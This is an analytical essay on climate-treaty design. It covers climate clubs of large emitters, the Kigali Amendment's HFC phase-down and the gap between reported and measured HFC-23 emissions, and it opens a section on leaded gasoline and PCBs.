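In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had stopped producing results in trade, climate and other fields. He proposed inviting only as many countries as it takes to solve a given problem. For climate change, he put that number at about 20 countries, which by his count emitted 75 percent of greenhouse gases. Naím expected critics to call this undemocratic, and replied that a small agreement could be the foundation for a larger one.

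The political scientist David Victor developed the idea of a climate deal among a few large emitters in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He thought diplomats were wrong to model climate treaties on the Montreal Protocol, with its fixed targets and timetables. A government can promise to pass a fuel standard but not to meet an emissions total, which also depends on economic growth and energy prices. Victor wanted a small group of countries to trade conditional offers, in which each country says what it will do alone and how much more it will do if others act too. Other countries could then negotiate to join, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began with 23 members in 1947.

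A small group can gain a lot by cooperating, but each member can gain even more by leaving. Suppose there are ten identical countries and a tonne of carbon dioxide does $10 of damage in each. Cuts become steadily more expensive, so a country's tenth million tonnes costs $10 a tonne to avoid and its sixtieth million costs $60 a tonne. A country acting alone cuts 10 million tonnes. Six countries acting together count the damage to all six, so each cuts 60 million tonnes. If one leaves, the other five each cut 50 million tonnes and the country that left cuts only 10 million.

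| | Each acts alone | Stays in the deal | Leaves the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cut by the six, million tonnes | 60 | 360 | 260 |
| Damage avoided in one country | $600 million | $3,600 million | $2,600 million |
| That country's costs | $50 million | $1,800 million | $50 million |
| Net gain | $550 million | $1,800 million | $2,550 million |

A country would gain $750 million more by leaving the deal than by staying. On these assumptions, no more than three countries would stay voluntarily, a result Scott Barrett derived in the 1990s. Negotiating with fewer countries makes a deal easier to write but does little to keep them from leaving.

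A penalty on non-members could hold a climate deal together. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the example, a tariff would keep the state from leaving if it cost that state more than $750 million a year. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff of a few percent could sustain a large club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but membership would be hard to sustain at $100. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked on the same principle, and South Korea joined shortly before they could hurt its exports.

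### Who is left outside

The six members in the example ignore $40 of the $100 in damage from each tonne because it falls on the other four countries. Small island states, which emit almost nothing and could lose their territory to the sea, are in the same position as those four. In 2009 a forum of large emitters endorsed a 2°C limit on warming, but the island states wanted 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement mentions 1.5°C largely because they and other vulnerable countries campaigned for it in talks they could attend.

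In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), the political theorist Robyn Eckersley accepted that smaller groups might negotiate better but objected to choosing their members by emissions alone. She proposed a council that would also include representatives of the most vulnerable countries. It would sacrifice some of the speed Naím wanted but have a better claim to speak for those affected.

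At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms of an accord in a private meeting. When they presented it to the full conference, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and several others objected to the text and to the fact that only a few countries had written it. The conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. The exclusion embarrassed the accord's sponsors and delayed the deal, but governments formally adopted most of its substance a year later in Cancún.

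Money is another difficulty for a club of large emitters, because its members would have to settle who pays whom. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol once richer countries had promised to pay the extra cost. A club would also have less reason to pay for sea walls in countries that emit little. Most promises of climate money have come out of the universal talks. At Copenhagen, for example, richer countries set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, which they reached two years late.

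Robert Falkner reviewed the main arguments for climate clubs in *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016). He concluded that clubs are unlikely to overcome the basic obstacles to an ambitious agreement, because the largest emitters disagree with one another and would continue to do so in a smaller group. Clubs could still help great powers talk and reward smaller groups of willing countries.

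A formal deal among the largest emitters might also give other countries an excuse not to cut their emissions. Politicians in many countries already say that their emissions are too small to matter. *'We're only 1% of emissions'* (2026), by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, found such claims in countries that together emit a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide.

### Five attempts

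EDGAR's country figures give the following approximate shares for the groups that governments have tried:

| Group | Members | Share of fossil CO₂ | What members agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership, 2005–2011 | 7 | 54% (2005) | Joint technology projects |
| Major Economies Forum, from 2009 | 17, including the EU | 77% (2024) | Regular talks and occasional declarations |
| US–China announcement, 2014 | 2 | 44% (2015) | A national target each |
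| Climate Club, from 2022 | G7 and EU at first, 36 by late 2023 | at least 27% (2024) | Cooperation on cleaner industry |
| Carbon market coalition, from 2025 | Brazil, China, the EU and others | about 44% (2024) | Work toward compatible carbon markets |

The Asia-Pacific Partnership included Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, with Canada joining in 2007. It had no emissions targets. Government officials and companies worked in eight task forces on subjects such as steel, cement and coal mining to spread more efficient equipment. Working by industry was a sensible way to reach large sources inside each country, but there was little funding. Australia's pledge of A$100 million over five years equaled about a tenth of a cent for each tonne the members emitted.

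Between 2005 and 2015, fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by 30 percent in the seven countries and by 10 percent in the rest of the world. China and India accounted for all of the seven countries' net increase, and they were industrializing quickly regardless of the partnership. The projects may have made some factories more efficient, but any effect is too small to see in the national totals.

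President Obama set up the Major Economies Forum in 2009 from a similar group that George W. Bush had convened. At its L'Aquila meeting that July, the members recognized the 2°C limit but could not agree on how much to cut global emissions by 2050. The forum also led to an annual meeting of energy ministers. The forum itself depended heavily on its American hosts. It lapsed after Donald Trump took office in 2017 and returned under Joe Biden in 2021.

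In September 2021 the United States and the EU used the forum to announce the Global Methane Pledge, a commitment to cut the world's methane emissions by 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030. More than 100 countries signed it at its launch that November, but China, India and Russia did not. Methane emissions were no lower in 2025 than the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's annual emissions report.

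The 2014 announcement by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is the best test of a small deal because it involved only two countries, the fewest a deal can have. The United States said it would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China said it would end the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030 and get about 20 percent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. Neither country faced a penalty for missing its targets.

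The announcement probably helped diplomacy more than it reduced emissions. It weakened the argument, prominent in the Senate's 1997 vote, that China would do nothing, and it made the Paris Agreement easier to reach a year later. The Agreement could take effect only once 55 countries with 55 percent of emissions had joined. When the United States and China joined in September 2016, they accounted for about 38 of the required 55 percentage points.

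American fossil carbon dioxide emissions were 21 percent below their 2005 level in 2024, and total greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. The target also covers other gases and subtracts what forests absorb, so the comparison isn't exact, but the United States appears to have missed it. China's emissions grew by 22 percent between 2015 and 2024 and may now be peaking. ECIU cites Chinese government data showing a fall of 0.3 percent in 2025, and CSIRO reports a projected fall of 0.9 percent for 2026. If emissions have peaked, China will have kept its promise several years early. Cheap solar panels and electric cars, a slump in construction and China's own plans could explain an early peak even without the 2014 deal.

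Germany proposed the Climate Club during its presidency of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, which approved the terms in December 2022. The club opened fully a year later with 36 members. They compare standards for low-carbon steel and cement and help developing countries find money and advice. China, India and Russia, which together emit 46 percent of fossil carbon dioxide, did not join. The club takes its name from Nordhaus but lacks the two features that made his version work, a common carbon price and a tariff on non-members.

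Brazil launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at the leaders' summit before COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém. Its founding supporters included China and the EU, which run the world's two best-known carbon markets, along with the United Kingdom, Canada, Mexico and Chile. They agreed to compare how they measure and account for emissions and how they treat offsets, and to explore links between their markets later.

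Linking would be difficult. An EU allowance cost roughly ten times as much as a Chinese one in late 2025. The EU caps total emissions from the plants it covers, whereas China has so far given its power plants allowances in proportion to their output, so the total can grow if they generate more. The coalition has members that the Climate Club lacks, but its founding declaration set no common price or limit, and it is too new to have had a measurable effect on emissions.

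### Washington and Antalya

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on January 27, 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. Also in January 2026, his administration announced that it would leave the 1992 climate convention. American emissions rose by 131.5 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's and equal to about a third of the net global increase. The United Nations' latest projections show more warming than earlier ones, partly because the United States has abandoned climate efforts, according to Arab News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

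Such a withdrawal damages a small group more than a large one. The Paris Agreement continued to operate after losing a country with about a ninth of the world's emissions. The 2014 deal depended on two governments, and from 2017 one of them no longer supported it.

The universal talks also have problems. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on November 22, 2026, two days late and without its main political declaration, the Antalya Pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak finance provisions, but not with that demand added. They put most of the blame on the EU, in an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.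 Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes a broader split over fossil fuels, money and historical responsibility.

Delegates still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage and has a board with a majority from developing countries. A club of large emitters would probably not have created such a fund. The parties failed to agree on their program for cutting emissions, guidance for national pledges, or how the convention should make decisions.

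Naím could cite Antalya as another failure of talks among nearly 200 countries. But the EU is one of the six largest emitters, so it would have a seat in almost any smaller group and could make the same demand there.

Carbon Brief reports that countries would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if they fully carried out their existing pledges. Even keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C to a minimum would require a 45 percent cut. The largest emitters have been slow to offer more. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the G20 countries, excluding the African Union, produced 77 percent of emissions, but only seven had set new targets for 2035 when the UN Environment Programme published its 2025 report.

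### From a national promise to a power plant

After signing the Montreal Protocol, the American government could meet its CFC limits by giving quotas to a few producers and importers. To meet the 2014 target, it needed separate rules for power plants, cars, appliances and gas wells, each with its own opponents. The main rule for power plants, the Clean Power Plan, never took effect. States and companies sued, the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and the next administration repealed it. Power companies reached the plan's goal for 2030 about a decade early anyway, mostly because gas and renewable power had become cheaper than coal.

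A smaller group of negotiating states could not have changed any of this. The United States and China agreed in 2014, but the American side of the deal then failed over domestic regulation and a change of president. The five attempts are a weaker test of Nordhaus's idea, because none had a tariff or other penalty. The closest measure to such a penalty is the EU's charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods, which began to apply in 2026. The EU imposed it alone, and many developing countries complained about it in Antalya.

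Many countries have cut their emissions without needing a deal among the largest emitters. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil carbon dioxide emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. They produce 26 percent of the world total. Growth in global carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land use, has slowed from 1.7 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

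The EU is the most successful group of states so far, although it is much more than a climate club. Its 27 members emitted 36 percent less greenhouse gas in 2025 than in 1990. Part of the fall came from the collapse of eastern Europe's heavy industry after communism rather than from climate policy. But the EU also has a court, a common budget that moves money to poorer members, and a carbon market that applies directly to about 10,000 power plants and factories. For each tonne a plant emits without an allowance, its operator owes a fine of more than €100 and must still hand in the missing allowance the following year.

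## The HFC phase-down under the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs in most new air conditioners and many refrigerators. They do not deplete ozone, but many warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Unlike carbon dioxide, they come from a few dozen chemical plants. If climate policy fails mainly because greenhouse gases have too many sources, governments should have found HFCs easy to control.

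The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included HFCs among the gases that richer countries promised to cut, but world HFC consumption was still growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. HFC production is now falling. But emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, are still far larger than countries report, although most of them should come from about 50 known plants.

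### Old companies and new plants

*Global HFC Refrigerant Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, a market report, profiles 11 companies, several of which are CFC makers under new names. DuPont spun off its refrigerants business as Chemours in 2015. Allied-Signal merged with Honeywell, which spun off its refrigerants business as Solstice in 2025. Atochem became Arkema, and the Mexican group Orbia owns ICI's former refrigerants business. Five of the 11 companies are Chinese. An HHI can't be calculated from the list without market shares, but the list suggests that HFCs have about as few important makers as CFCs had.

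TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) counts plants instead of companies. For 2023, countries reported on 52 plants that make HCFCs or HFCs and could release HFC-23. China had 23 of them, the United States 10, India five, and the EU and Japan four each. The other six were in Argentina, Mexico, Russia and the two Koreas. China is now the largest producer and exporter of HFCs, and Indian companies have been adding capacity.

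American and European companies kept their lead in the next generation of refrigerants, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days or weeks and so barely warm the climate. Honeywell and DuPont jointly developed HFO-1234yf to replace HFC-134a in car air conditioners, and Honeywell held key patents on its use. An EU law that barred HFC-134a from all new cars from 2017 gave the companies a market. HFO production has also begun to move east, but often under Western control. In India, for example, Navin Fluorine makes HFOs under contract for Honeywell.

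These companies could expect a large share of the replacement market, so they stood to profit from a limit on HFCs. DuPont's chemists had once hoped for the same from a limit on CFCs. Chinese and Indian producers stood to lose a business in which they had only recently become competitive, and their customers might have to pay for Western patents. The patents predate the first formal proposals for a treaty limit, so they are better evidence that the companies expected to profit than anything the companies said afterwards.

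### Seven years of talks

In 2008, the environmental group NRDC was among the first to propose regulating HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). A year later, the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius formally proposed an amendment, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own. China, India and Brazil objected at first, arguing that HFCs belonged under the climate convention because these gases do not harm ozone. They also worried about the price of substitutes.

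Agreements among large emitters helped bring about the phase-down. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, and later that year 26 countries backed a phase-down around a G20 summit, as Shankleman reports in *G20 steps up pressure on manufacturers to tackle HFC emissions*. Neither statement limited HFCs, but both moved the issue into a treaty that could set limits. Delegates agreed to the amendment at 7:45 a.m. on October 15, 2016, after negotiating all night.

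India and several hot countries in the Gulf wanted more time, so the amendment divides the Article 5 parties into two groups:

| Group | Baseline years for HFCs | First limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019, 40% in 2024 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020, 35% in 2025 | 85% cut in 2036 |
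| Article 5 Group 1: China and most others | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024, 10% cut in 2029 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| Article 5 Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028, 10% cut in 2032 | 85% cut in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes part of the country's old HCFC allowance, 65 percent of it for Article 5 parties, so a country that had not yet switched to HFCs could still increase its use of them. The late baseline years gave producers a reason to make more HFCs before the limits began, because every extra tonne made in those years raised the later limit. For India, those years run to the end of 2026.

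The limits apply to production and consumption, as they did for CFCs, but they weight each gas by how much it warms the climate. A quota of one million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent covers 699 tonnes of HFC-134a (warming potential 1,430) or 1,481 tonnes of HFC-32 (warming potential 675). A company can therefore sell more refrigerant under the same quota by switching to one with a lower warming potential.

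### Quotas for companies

China accepted the amendment in 2021 and has given companies yearly HFC quotas since 2024. Producers need a quota for each gas, and a separate cap limits how much of it they can sell in China. Producers seem to have benefited. CHEAA, China's household appliance association, says prices for HFC-32 and other HFCs rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, raising costs for appliance makers. The government then raised the 2026 quota to ease supply. This is close to what Peltzman's theory predicts, since the regulator let a concentrated industry earn more until its customers, who are also large companies, began to suffer.

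China has also set up a system of quotas, licenses and registration that covers controlled chemicals from manufacture to disposal. *China übertrifft Ziele zur Eindämmung von Treibhausgasen* (陈, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 enterprises have registered. Only a few dozen of them can be producers, so the rest are presumably dealers, users and recyclers, the kind of small firms that Chinese inspectors had overlooked before the illegal CFC-11 episode.

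Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) quotes a vice minister as saying that China has cut its use of HFCs by 759 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with its baseline. The baseline is about 905 million tonnes a year, so the figure must be a total over several years. The baseline also includes part of the HCFC allowance, so a country can be well below it without ever having used fewer HFCs, and some of China's reduction may be of this kind.

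The U.S. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, and President Trump signed it. The law has the same end point as the treaty, an 85 percent cut by 2036. EPA gives production and import allowances to a few producers and several dozen importers, mostly based on their past activity, much as it did for CFCs. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. Chemical companies and makers of air conditioners lobbied for both measures.

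EPA has had more trouble regulating further down the supply chain. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow it to ban disposable refrigerant cylinders or require a tracking code on each one. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed to delay some of the deadlines by which new supermarket refrigerators and other equipment must stop using the most powerful HFCs. The proposal did not change the production limits, which Congress wrote into the law, but it could raise HFC prices because buyers would want more HFCs while the supply kept shrinking.

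### Smuggling into Europe

The EU started its own phase-down in 2015, before the amendment existed. In 2018 it cut the quota to 63 percent of the baseline, and prices of common refrigerants rose several-fold. The same gases remained cheap in Turkey, Ukraine and Russia. Smugglers drove cylinders across the border in vans and cars or, like CFC smugglers before them, falsely declared cargoes to be in transit. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that illegal imports in 2018 were about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 16 percent of the legal quota. The estimate compared trade records, so it could have missed gas that smugglers never declared.

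The quota system made Europe's importers harder to monitor. Newcomers could apply for a free share of a reserve, and by 2018 over a thousand companies held quotas, including some set up only to get a quota. In 2024 the EU began to require experience in the trade, and it now charges €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

European producers hired private investigators to find smugglers and opened a hotline for tips, because their quotas were worth money only if others could not get around the limit. Oye and Maxwell describe this kind of support from regulated firms.

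### Results after ten years

By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat says almost all parties have met their first targets.

Those targets were easy for most Article 5 parties, which only had to stay below a generous baseline. Even so, EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with recent data were above their baselines. Some of those figures were for 2023, a year before the freeze took effect, so not every case was a violation.

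Production and consumption in Article 5 parties as a whole began to fall in 2023, a year before any limit applied but right after the baseline years ended for most of these parties. Producers may have kept output high through 2022 to get larger quotas and then reduced it. The decline in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence that the treaty is working than it looks, and the 10 percent cut in 2029 will be a harder test. Emissions will fall later than production because existing equipment holds a large bank of HFCs.

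Without the Kigali Amendment, HFC emissions were projected to grow from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the phase-down will avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

Funding the phase-down has become harder. TEAP estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. In Kigali in November 2026, governments settled on $695 million, or 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years, including some from a budget that IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* put at just under $1 billion.

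EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reports that the United States said in 2025 that the last budget had been too high and that the fund was unlikely to approve spending much more than half of it. The leftover money gives this complaint some support. EIA instead thought TEAP's estimate was too low, partly because it left out the cost of collecting and destroying old gas. So far the fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of $1.9 million per country.

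### A by-product of known plants

HFC-23 should be the easiest HFC of all to control. Nearly all of it forms by accident in plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also the raw material for Teflon and similar plastics. Chloroform reacts with hydrogen fluoride to give HCFC-22, and some of the product reacts once more:

CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl

The second-to-last compound in the second line, CHF₃, is HFC-23. A plant produces 1 to 4 kilograms of it for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22. The gas lasts about 222 years in the atmosphere, and each tonne warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to IISD. The treaty is ending the use of HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, but it still permits production for plastics, as the South China Morning Post points out. Plastics production used 990,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2024, most of the world's output.

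Burning the by-product, HFC-23, is cheap. TEAP estimates that an incinerator costs $1.25 million to $3.5 million, plus $300,000 to $600,000 a year to run. A plant that makes 25,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 2 percent as much HFC-23 would have 500 tonnes to destroy, equivalent to 7.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even at the top of both ranges, with the incinerator paid off over ten years, this would cost $950,000 a year, or about 13 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. But the owner gains nothing by destroying the gas and can vent it for free.

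For some years, buyers of carbon credits paid plants in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, a by-product, under a Kyoto Protocol program. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, and critics suspected some plants of making extra HFC-23 to sell more credits. The EU, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required parties that ratified it to destroy HFC-23 from these plants "to the extent practicable".

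### Reading emissions from the air

As with CFC-11, scientists infer HFC-23 emissions from how much of the gas is in the air and how quickly it breaks down:

emissions = yearly increase + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average concentration of HFC-23 rose by 0.97 parts per trillion between 2022 and 2023, to 36.8. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. The air held roughly 450,000 tonnes, and dividing that by the gas's atmospheric lifetime of 222 years gives an annual loss of about 2,000 tonnes. Emissions must have equalled the increase plus the loss, or around 14,000 tonnes.

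The scientists get nearly the same answer, 14,200 ± 700 tonnes, with a more detailed model that has 12 boxes of air. Adam and colleagues (2024) give 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. The assumed lifetime caused much of the uncertainty about CFC-11, but a 10 percent error in it would change the HFC-23 estimate by only about 200 tonnes.

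| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Formed in plants, as reported for 2023 | 24,376 |
| Released by those plants, as reported for 2023 | 959 |
| Released by all known sources, TEAP's estimate for recent years | 1,500–3,500 |
| Released in 2023, inferred from the air | 14,000 ± 900 |

Measured emissions were almost 15 times what plants reported for 2023, and four to nine times TEAP's estimate for all known sources. The 2024 paper's figure of five times what countries had reported is based on reports for 2021. At least 10,000 tonnes of the emissions are unexplained, and they warm the climate as much as the carbon dioxide from about 100 average power plants.

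### The sources that stations can see

The Gosan station in South Korea, which helped trace the illegal CFC-11, also records HFC-23 from neighboring countries. A European network does the same for the countries around it.

| Region | From the air, 2023, tonnes | Reported, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 0.04 (all of Japan) |
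| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (2022, all industrial sources) |

North Korea is the only country whose report matches the measurements, though the margin of error is as large as the estimate. South Korea's report of zero emissions covers only chemical plants, which makes it less suspicious. The country also reported to the UN climate convention that it released about 184 tonnes in 2022 from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics factories.

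Uses of that kind can't explain the Chinese figure. China's quota for HFC-23 made for sale is a little over 2,300 tonnes a year. Even if all of it escaped in eastern China, the total would be only 3,200 tonnes after adding the 900 that plants reported. Emissions from eastern China have fallen from 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and that drop accounts for about 80 percent of the worldwide decline since then. But they still make up about 40 percent of the gap.

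The official destruction figure does not fit these measurements either. According to 陈, the same vice minister said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years. Chinese plants reported forming about 19,300 tonnes in 2023. If eastern China alone released 5,600 tonnes, at most 13,700 tonnes were left to destroy, unless plants formed more HFC-23 than they reported or much of the released gas came from another source.

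The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes that nobody has located. No station can yet measure recent emissions from Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, but these five countries reported only 7 percent of the HFC-23 that formed in 2023, or roughly 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, and TEAP's highest estimate for other sources were right, about 4,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. The rest must come from parts of China or Japan that the Gosan station can't monitor, or from unreported gas.

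### Other explanations

A little HFC-23 forms in the atmosphere when some newer refrigerants break down, at most 215 tonnes a year according to laboratory experiments published in 2025. Teflon production may add 100 to 1,000 tonnes, not counting the HFC-23 that forms when its raw material is made. HCFC-22 plants also sell hydrochloric acid containing traces of the gas, which escape where the buyer stores the acid. TEAP calculates that this could release 700 tonnes a year. It included all the industrial sources in its estimate and found none that had started or grown enough since 2015 to explain the gap.

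From 1995 to 2014, reported and measured emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, give or take 1,000. Then a few developing countries reported destroying or reusing over 15,000 tonnes more than before. Measured emissions should have dropped sharply, but they rose, and by 2018 or 2019 the gap had reached about 15,000 tonnes.

The simplest explanation is that plants destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported. Montzka and colleagues do not conclude this, because air measurements can't show whether a report was false or the gas came from an unknown source. They also find signs that much of the reported destruction took place. In 2023 the world emitted 1.1 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 it made. The figure would have been about 2 without any destruction and about 0.1 if incinerators had worked properly.

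Operators can report emissions incorrectly without lying. TEAP gives the example of an operator who tests the main vent four times a year and honestly reports zero because the gas happened to be going to the incinerator each time. Argentina and India reported zero for 2023, and Mexico reported four kilograms. TEAP could not fully explain why reported emissions per plant differ so much between countries.

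The formulas that countries use can also hide leaks. Indian producers add the gas they send to the incinerator to the change in their stocks. This sum measures only the gas they captured, so it omits any that escapes before the meter. China calculates emissions by subtracting the amount destroyed, sold or stored from the amount formed. Its reported 938 tonnes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 5 percent error in the amount formed would be as large as the reported emissions.

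Until a national standard took effect in March 2026, China had no standard method, and visiting experts chose one for each plant. Some plants did not take daily samples because the gas at the sampling point contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid. In February 2026, the environment ministry trained managers and technicians from every company concerned, together with local officials, in a single workshop of about 120 people. The world's motorists are too numerous to train this way. It is too early to tell whether the reports have improved.

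### What governments decided

HFC-23 was among the most hotly debated subjects when the parties met in 2024. In 2025 they asked their experts for more analysis and invited countries to explain how they calculate emissions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*. Responding was voluntary, and only China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent further information.

In Kigali in November 2026, TEAP told the parties that it still could not explain the difference and questioned whether the reports were complete. In response, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for another scientific report. They could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations, many of which would fill gaps in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also did not agree on new measures against illegal trade.

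The Kigali Amendment does not give international inspectors access to the plants that generate HFC-23, although there are few enough plants to visit every one each year. The Montreal Protocol relies on each government to check its own industry, except at plants that receive money to control HFC-23. Under the carbon credit program, outside auditors had to confirm that a plant had destroyed the gas before it could sell its credits. The Multilateral Fund requires independent checks at the plants in Mexico and Argentina that it pays to control HFC-23. To sell fluorinated gases in the EU, sellers must also show that the HFC-23 formed in making them was destroyed or recovered.

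The number of plants changed little in 2015, when reports and measurements began to disagree, so the small number of plants can't explain why the reports had been accurate before. Payment for verified destruction may explain part of their earlier accuracy, though many plants also admitted to venting the gas in those years, because no rule required them to destroy it. Having few sources makes inspection affordable, but a government or an outside body must still be willing to inspect them.

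### Few makers or an existing treaty

HFCs had few producers, but the Montreal Protocol's production limits, trade rules and fund were also already in place. Nitrous oxide helps separate the effects of these two advantages. It depletes ozone as well as warming the climate, so the parties could have added it to the same treaty and used the same fund. But it comes mainly from fertilized soil on millions of farms, and the parties have never limited it.

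| | Under the Montreal Protocol's rules | Under the climate treaties alone |
|---|---|---|
| Few makers | HFCs since 2016: binding limits, production falling | HFCs from 1997 to 2016: rapid growth |
| Many sources | Nitrous oxide could have been added, but has no limit | Carbon dioxide: still rising |

Only one of the four combinations produced binding limits that cover nearly every country. This suggests that HFCs needed both a small number of makers and a treaty designed to regulate them. Having few makers did not bring HFCs such limits under Kyoto, and the treaty that now limits HFCs has not limited nitrous oxide. The comparison is imperfect, since air conditioners can run on other gases but farmers have no full substitute for nitrogen fertilizer. Patented HFOs were not on sale in 1997, so some of the change after 2016 may have come from better substitutes rather than a better treaty.

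The fund's effect is harder to isolate because Article 5 parties agreed to the amendment expecting richer countries to pay, but began cutting HFCs before most of the money for HFC plans had reached them. If the fund keeps receiving about half of what its experts recommend, the 2029 cut may show how much the promise of funding mattered.

One U.S. administration pulled out of the Paris Agreement but stayed in the Kigali Amendment. American companies sell the chemicals that replace HFCs, and they had asked for the limits.

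## Leaded gasoline and PCBs

Before Thomas Midgley introduced CFCs, the engineer gave General Motors another profitable chemical, tetraethyl lead. In 1921 he found that adding a little of it to gasoline prevents "knock", the premature firing of fuel that reduces an engine's power. Four companies eventually made the entire American supply of tetraethyl lead. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily compounds that resist fire and insulate electrical equipment, had only one American maker, Monsanto. Having few makers was not enough to make either harmful product disappear quickly. Motorists burned leaded gasoline until 2021, and PCBs are still in use.

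### One laboratory for an industry

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell the lead additive, and DuPont manufactured much of it. That year five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died and dozens went to hospital after convulsions, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined a few hundred men. The committee saw no good grounds for a ban. It wanted the government to keep studying the question, but the government left most of that work to the industry.

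For the next four decades the leading American authority was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was funded largely by Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe argued that the body naturally contains lead and that levels below 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood are harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this, estimating that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The American Petroleum Institute, which had funded some of Patterson's research, stopped doing so.

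Because only a few companies made lead additives for gasoline, each had enough at stake to pay for research that helped them all, as Olson's theory predicts. In 1974 DuPont had about 38 percent of American sales, Ethyl 34, PPG 16 and Nalco 12, according to the record of a later antitrust case. That gives an HHI of about 3,000, close to the figure for American CFC-12 producers in 1986. The British company Associated Octel, which a group of oil companies owned for decades, supplied much of the rest of the world.

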